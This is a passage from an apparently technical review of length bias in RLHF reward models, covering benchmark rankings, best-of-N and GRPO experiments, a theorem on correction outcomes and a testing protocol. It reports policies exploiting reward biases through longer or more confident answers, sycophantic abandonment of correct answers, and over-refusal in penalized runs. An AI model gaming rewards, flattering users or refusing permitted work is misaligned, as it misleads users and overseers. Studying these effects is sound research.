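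This approach could expose a judge that picks the better answer because it is longer, but it requires written reasons, which an ordinary reward model doesn't give. The training runs also can't show whether fidelity predicts length growth, because Lai and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer that exceeded the reference length by more than a set margin of 40% to 60%.

### A ranking of six reward models

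Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs in which both answers are generally good but only one meets a particular user's needs. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, then used each one to select from 16 answers and to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters using PPO. A larger language model scored how well the trained model's answers met each user's criteria.

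The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.257 for best-of-N and 0.371 for PPO. For two older sets of personalized pairs, it was at most 0.143. Ma and colleagues overstate this result when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, because with six reward models a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their confidence intervals show that roughly a thousand pairs per topic measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but the correlation is still computed from only six models.

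In the individual runs, benchmark accuracy was only loosely related to the policy's score after training. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six reward models on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it came second, with its average score rising from 0.136 to 0.329. The larger InternLM2-20B was more accurate, but training with it lowered the score to 0.077.

Skywork-Llama-8B, whose Hard accuracy on RM-Bench is 86.5%, produced a policy that scored 0.142 on average, almost unchanged from the start. The policy scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions, but only 0.043 on the arts and 0.022 on society. These runs had no KL penalty and used a very small policy, so the collapses may be due more to the training setup than to the reward model. The runs still show that high Hard accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result under such conditions.

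### The closest evidence on length

Three studies more directly address whether measured length bias leads to longer answers. The first is another comparison by Liu and colleagues, who used only the RM-Bench chat pairs with a concise correct answer and a detailed wrong one. They compared each reward model's accuracy on these pairs with the length-control score of the corresponding policy. This score is the relative change in the policy's AlpacaEval win rate when the benchmark adjusts for length. Higher accuracy was associated with better length-control scores.

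This compares a measure of length bias with an outcome related to length, but the outcome is based on AlpacaEval's length adjustment rather than a token count. Since all four policies started from the same model, differences in the score probably partly reflect how much longer each policy's answers became in training. They may also reflect how strongly length affects the benchmark judge's judgments of each policy's answers. The comparison again includes only four reward models.

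Zhao and colleagues used reward models corrected with a fitted length curve for DPO and best-of-N, and got higher length-controlled win rates than with the baseline reward models. These results do not show how much growth in response length a given improvement on pairs split by length would prevent.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) varied length bias more deliberately, by training reward models with different strengths of a regularization term meant to weaken the link between reward and length. It then trained policies against these models with PPO. It also ranked responses by reward and calculated the average length at each rank. Stronger regularization moved shorter responses toward the top, and the regularized models led to better performance than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty. However, the ranking test uses ordinary responses, so quality can affect it just as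 it affects a correlation. The policies also differed in their PPO settings, so the better performance may not be due to the reward models alone.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured length sensitivity on controlled pairs for many reward models and then recorded how much each one lengthened a policy's answers in training. The evidence that the measures predict outcomes is therefore strongest for quality under best-of-N and weakest for length growth in training, which tests of length bias are meant to predict.

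Filling part of the gap would take little work. In the best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues, 113 reward models chose from the same answers. Subtracting the average length of the 16 candidates from the length of each winner would show how strongly each reward model selects for length. Scoring a common set of padded and rewritten answers with the same models would show whether the controlled measures predict that selection.

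The training version would cost far more:

1. Train about 30 reward models from the same base model as the policy, varying how often the longer answer wins in their training data. Include some that penalize length. Sharing a base model and training prompts avoids the mismatches that spoiled some of the PPO runs above.
2. Take answers from the starting policy and make padded versions, double rewrites and equal-length pairs. Divide each length effect by the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same prompt, so that reward models with different scales are comparable. Record Hard accuracy and within-prompt correlation as rival predictors.
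3. Train a policy against every reward model with the same algorithm, prompts and KL penalty, using several random seeds. Set the length limit high enough that answers rarely reach it.
4. Save checkpoints throughout, and compare the policies' lengths at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.
5. Ask people to judge answers from before and after training, so that useful detail does not count as exploitation.

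Thirty reward models would give the study about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With four models, only an observed correlation above 0.95 would be significant at the 5% level.

The experiment also needs a control for the training algorithm, which can lengthen answers by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces one such effect to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides each response's contribution to the training update by the response's length. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer becomes 0.01 per token over 100 tokens but 0.0025 per token over 400, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. The paper found a similar division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO.

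This complicates the Qwen3-8B result, in which average length doubled under GRPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* attributes the growth to a policy exploiting length bias in the reward, but some of it may have come from the algorithm. Repeating a few runs without the division by length would show how much the algorithm contributed. A run with a reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct would show how much length grows when the reward doesn't directly favor longer responses.

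The most useful result would be a comparison of the predictors. Within-prompt correlation takes much less work to measure than the effect of padding or rewriting. If it predicted length growth just as well, developers who only want to forecast length could skip the controlled pairs.

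## Why a reward model that passes the test can still fail in training

A controlled test measures how a reward model scores a fixed set of responses, but how much training changes a policy also depends on what the reference policy tends to write and how strongly the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The same reward model can therefore make one policy's answers slightly longer and another's far longer, and a correction that looks perfect on the test can still make the trained policy worse.

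### From points per token to longer answers

The RLHF objective described earlier, with its β-weighted penalty for leaving the reference policy, has an exact solution, on which Lamparth and colleagues build their analysis:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

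If one of two correct answers to the same prompt is 50 tokens longer, it scores 0.5 points more under the toy reward of 2q + 0.01n. At β = 0.5, its probability relative to the shorter one rises by a factor of e^(0.5/0.5), about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, about 148.

The effect on average length is easy to derive if the reference policy's lengths for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and if length is independent of correctness. The exponential factor then splits into exp(2q / β), which changes only how often answers are correct, and exp(bn / β), which changes only their length. Here b is the slope, the number of reward points per token. The new distribution of lengths is proportional to

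exp(−(n − m)² / 2s²) × exp(bn / β).

Completing the square in n turns this into a constant times

exp(−(n − m − bs²/β)² / 2s²).

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean has moved by

shift in mean length = b × s² / β = slope × variance / β.

If the slope is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 50 tokens, the slope times the variance is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25. Dividing this by β gives the increase in average answer length, which is 50 tokens at β = 0.5 and 250 tokens at β = 0.1.

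Ranking accuracy does not determine the reward's slope in length, the variance of response length, or β. The reward 4q + 0.02n ranks every pair exactly as 2q + 0.01n does, but its slope is twice as large, so the length shift at β = 0.5 is 100 tokens instead of 50. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. The variance depends on the reference policy. If its response lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens instead of 50, the original toy reward would add 200 tokens. The developer chooses β separately from the test.

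A harder test doesn't remove the problem. If every wrong answer is 150 tokens longer than the correct one, the toy reward and 2q + 0.001n both rank every pair correctly. But at β = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens in answer length, training on the toy reward adds 50 tokens to the average answer, while training on 2q + 0.001n adds 5.

Answers can also get longer because more of them are correct. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and the correct ones average 30 tokens longer, with a standard deviation of 50 tokens in each group. At β = 0.5, about 99% of the trained policy's answers are correct, which adds about 15 tokens to the average before any reward for length. With that reward included, the total shift is about 65 tokens. The shift therefore depends on how features such as correctness and length are related in the reference policy's answers, and a fixed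 test set may not contain the same relationships.

### Four outcomes with identical test scores

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence to prove a limit on what tests of length corrections can establish. They compare two optimal policies, one for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They then look at the change in average true quality and at the change in other features that do not contribute to quality, such as a confident tone. Their main categories are:

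- success, in which quality rises and the other features stay the same;
- contaminated success, in which quality rises but another feature changes too;
- bias substitution, in which another feature changes and quality does not rise;
- overcorrection, in which quality falls and the other features stay the same.

The theorem is that the same reward model, correction and test set can lead to any of these four outcomes, depending only on the reference policy. Every score calculated from the test set is the same in all four cases, including accuracy, win rates, correlations and even scores that use each test response's true quality, which no real benchmark has. Adding more test categories wouldn't help, because their responses would also be fixed.

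The proof uses three abstract features, which are easier to follow as length, confidence and quality. Each one is measured in standard deviations from its average. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model computes

reward = length + confidence + quality,

and the correction removes the length term. On the test set, the three features are independent and normally distributed. The correction lowers the correlation between reward and length from 0.58 to zero, and raises the share of pairs ranked in order of true quality from about 70% to 75%. By either measure, it looks like a clear improvement.

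In the reference policies, length can correlate with the other two features, while confidence and quality remain uncorrelated with each other. The length-shift formula extends to this case. Each point of reward for length moves average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, divided by β, and moves average quality in the same way. Removing the length term therefore changes

average confidence by −(length–confidence correlation) / β,

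average quality by −(length–quality correlation) / β.

The table uses β = 1. The proof allows any small positive length–quality correlation for policy C, and 0.25 is one such value.

| Reference policy | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
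| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row, so even checking that the trained policy writes shorter responses would not distinguish the four outcomes.

The corrected reward raises quality by 1 above the reference policy in all four cases, so whether the correction helps depends on how the biased reward would have affected quality. Under policy D, longer answers tend to be better, so a bonus for length also raises quality, and removing the bonus loses that gain. Under policy A, longer answers tend to be worse, so the bonus lowers quality and removing it helps.

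"Bias substitution" is a slightly misleading name for policy C, because confidence falls there, bringing the tone closer to the reference policy's than it was under the biased reward. Confidence would rise as length falls only if the two were negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5 would raise confidence by 0.5 and leave all the test scores unchanged. A negative correlation is plausible, because caveats and expressions of doubt take extra words.

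Other features of real responses vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. A reward that favors short answers could therefore increase flattery. When the researchers asked the same models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable association with length.

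The theorem shows that these four cases can exist, not that they are equally common. Test scores can still provide useful evidence about policies that resemble the ones developers usually train. But a developer can't use them alone to certify that a correction worked.

### What would be enough

The matching positive result is that measurements from both trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. A researcher needs to measure the change in average true quality and the change in the average of every other feature that should not affect quality. The proof is short because these changes define the categories, but the result is useful for knowing what to measure.

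The result assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses, that no feature is an exact combination of the others, and that each feature can be changed while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption can fail for length and formatting, since a five-word response can't contain ten bullet points. The researcher also has to know the true quality and have a complete list of the irrelevant features. In practice, researchers have to use correctness or human judgement in place of true quality, and any list will be incomplete.

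Averages can also hide changes. If training makes half of the answers much more confident and the other half much less so, average confidence may stay the same.

The impossibility proof does not cover a test set drawn from the reference policy. With such a test set, a developer who knows β can weight each response by exp(reward / β), scale the weights to add up to 1 within each prompt, and use them to estimate averages under the optimal policy. The developer can do this with both the original and corrected rewards to estimate all the necessary changes without training.

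This works only if the reference policy already writes responses like those the trained policy will favor. In the toy example at β = 0.5, the length term moves the mean by one standard deviation, and 10,000 weighted responses give about as much precision as 3,700 unweighted ones. At β = 0.1, the length term moves the mean by five standard deviations. Only about one reference response in 3.5 million is as long as the new mean, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the few longest responses in the sample.

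### A length penalty in GRPO training

To see whether a correction could have side effects in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO. They used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

training reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps, with β = 0.02. They tested the policies on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which require a written answer, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct. Brackets show 95% intervals.

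| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
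| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |

The strongest penalty cut the average length from 204 to 170 tokens, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. MMLU accuracy did not fall, which makes a general loss of knowledge unlikely.

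Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful bias substitution, in which the penalty discouraged hedging and the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers that remained. The increase in confidence fits that account, but it was small compared with the loss of accuracy. They did not directly test whether the policy's reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They also did not check whether the penalized policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy.

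Without the penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, partly because the training setup cut them off at 256. At λ = 4, the penalty brought the average back to roughly its starting length, and none of the harms was clear. At λ = 8, it pushed the average 22 tokens below the starting length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that too strong a penalty can do serious damage unrelated to the feature it targets, but only weak evidence that a penalty just strong enough to cancel the growth in length does so. The wide interval for accuracy at λ = 8 suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

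Unlike some other features, sycophancy showed no clear change as the penalty increased. The researchers measured it by asking the policy "are you sure?" and recording how often it abandoned a correct answer. The rates were 0.58, 0.65 and 0.60, with overlapping intervals, so someone who had checked only sycophancy would have missed the problem.

Skywork-Llama-8B has other preferences that a policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that rewrote responses without changing their length and compared the rewards with a language model's judgements. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward even though the language model judged them undesirable, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from an official. They also cite PPO runs with a length penalty in which quality still declined late in training and the policies began refusing too much. No measurements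 compared these refusals with those of an unpenalised policy, so the runs do not show that the penalty caused them.

The length-shift formula shows which quantities affect answer length and in which direction, but it can't forecast the length after a particular run. The GRPO penalty of λ = 8 is 0.08 points per token. If lengths had a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the formula would predict a reduction of 0.08 × 2,500 / 0.02 = 10,000 tokens, which is impossible for answers of about 200 tokens. The formula doesn't account for the fact that lengths can't be negative, that GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group of responses, or that 600 steps may not come close to the optimum.

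### Two length corrections under best-of-N

Best-of-N isn't affected by reward scale, because doubling every reward leaves the winner unchanged. It can still reveal that a length correction works on responses pooled across many prompts but fails among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues used it to compare their correction with Huang and colleagues' correction, which fits a curve to reward and length over responses to many prompts and subtracts it from the reward.

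Their correction changes the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers that the final layer turns into a reward. They average this list over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, using the grade-school mathematics responses described earlier. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p called a probe. For a new response with representation h, the correction replaces h with

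h − (p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h extends along the probe. If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the reward falls by (p · h)(w · p). The second factor is the same for every response. The correction therefore subtracts a fixed multiple of an internal signal associated with verbosity, whereas the fitted curve depends only on the number of characters.

On the mathematics answers, the probe's results would pass a controlled test of length sensitivity. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was verbose and barely changed when it was concise. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its 45.8% with concise ones, because it could no longer use length to pick the correct answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

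The same probe raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.369 to 0.441. One might expect this increase from removing a penalty on verbosity, but a developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse.

Fein and colleagues built new probes for best-of-N on open-ended questions. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, and they used the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt in place of the verbose and concise answers. They fitted the curve to responses to the same prompts and tested both corrections on 512 other prompts. The win rates below compare responses selected with the corrected reward against those selected with the original, after AlpacaEval's length adjustment. A rate of 50% means no difference.

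| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | With probe | With fitted curve | Win rate, probe | Win rate, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

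The fitted curve reduced the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In absolute value, the within-prompt correlation shrank for DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B but grew for the other three, and all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter responses. With the probe, the within-prompt average fell to 0.04.

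The earlier example with two prompts shows how this can happen. The reward fell by 0.02 points per token within each prompt, but the prompt asking for an explanation had longer responses and higher rewards, so a straight line through all six responses rises by about 0.01 points per token. Subtracting that line reduces the pooled correlation from 0.82 to zero. But it also increases the length penalty within each prompt from 0.02 to about 0.03 points per token, which makes the length bias worse for best-of-N.

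The opposite happened on grade-school mathematics, where the fitted curve made the newer models favor longer solutions.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | With probe | With fitted curve | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, probe | Accuracy, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
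| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

A likely reason is that harder problems lead to longer solutions and more mistakes. Across problems, longer responses would then have lower rewards, so subtracting that trend gives the longer solution extra points even when two solutions address the same problem.

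The effects on quality were smaller than the changes in correlation. The probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The fitted curve lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 test questions, and had little effect on the other four models. On AlpacaEval, the probe brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation closer to zero, yet the judge preferred the responses chosen by the original reward model. A within-prompt correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a reward model chooses better responses.

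The comparison favored the probe in some ways. The AlpacaEval probes were built from long and short responses to the same prompt, which matches the measure on which they did well. The researchers used one setting of the fitted curve for every reward model, although the curve's developers let users tune its strength. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers that report these results, so the group that developed the probe also tested the rival method. A fairer test would subtract each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the curve.

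The fitted curve can work in training. Huang and colleagues used it to relabel preference data for DPO in four combinations of language model and reward model, and they report better length-controlled win rates in all four.

### A protocol for testing a reward model or a correction

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify success as they define it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Of the other 25, twelve reported better policies after training but did not measure the necessary range of other features, and thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality.

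The following protocol combines their recommendations with the controlled pairs described in earlier sections. The first three steps require no policy training.

1. Measure the length effect on padded or twice-rewritten responses, in reward points per token. Also record the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt, before and after any correction.
2. Sample several dozen responses per prompt from the policy that training will start from. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between length and reward and divide it by the planned β. This is a first estimate of how far the average length will move, and it is most reliable when β is large.
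3. Run best-of-N on those responses with the original reward and the corrected one. Compare the winners' length, quality, stated confidence, sycophancy and formatting.
4. Train short runs with both rewards, using the same starting policy and several random seeds, and make the same comparisons. Use answer keys or human judges for quality, since a language model used as a judge may share the reward model's preferences.
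5. If quality falls, repeat the runs with 25%, 50% and 75% of the correction.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second starting policy from a different model family.

The first step needs the standard deviation because a correction can change the scale of the rewards as well as their dependence on length. If half of the answers are correct and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, removing the length term from the toy reward lowers the standard deviation of the rewards from 1.12 to 1. Some PPO implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation, so in those runs the correction would also increase the weight of correctness by about 12%. In runs that do not normalise rewards, rescaling the corrected rewards to their original standard deviation before training makes it easier to separate the effect of scale from the effect of length dependence.

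The fifth step distinguishes a correction that is too strong from one that removes useful information. If a partial correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was probably too strong. For policy D in the theorem's example, removing a fraction c of the length term lowers quality by 0.5c at β = 1, so even a small correction does harm. In that case, the developer should leave the length term alone or find a way to directly reward the quality that accompanies length.

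Small differences between runs may be noise, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a feature as changed only if the difference exceeds its sampling error, for example 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval. With ten independent features, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one crossed that threshold by accident. They accept this risk because they consider a missed side effect worse than a false alarm. A developer can reduce the risk by repeating the runs with new seeds and checking whether the same feature changes again.
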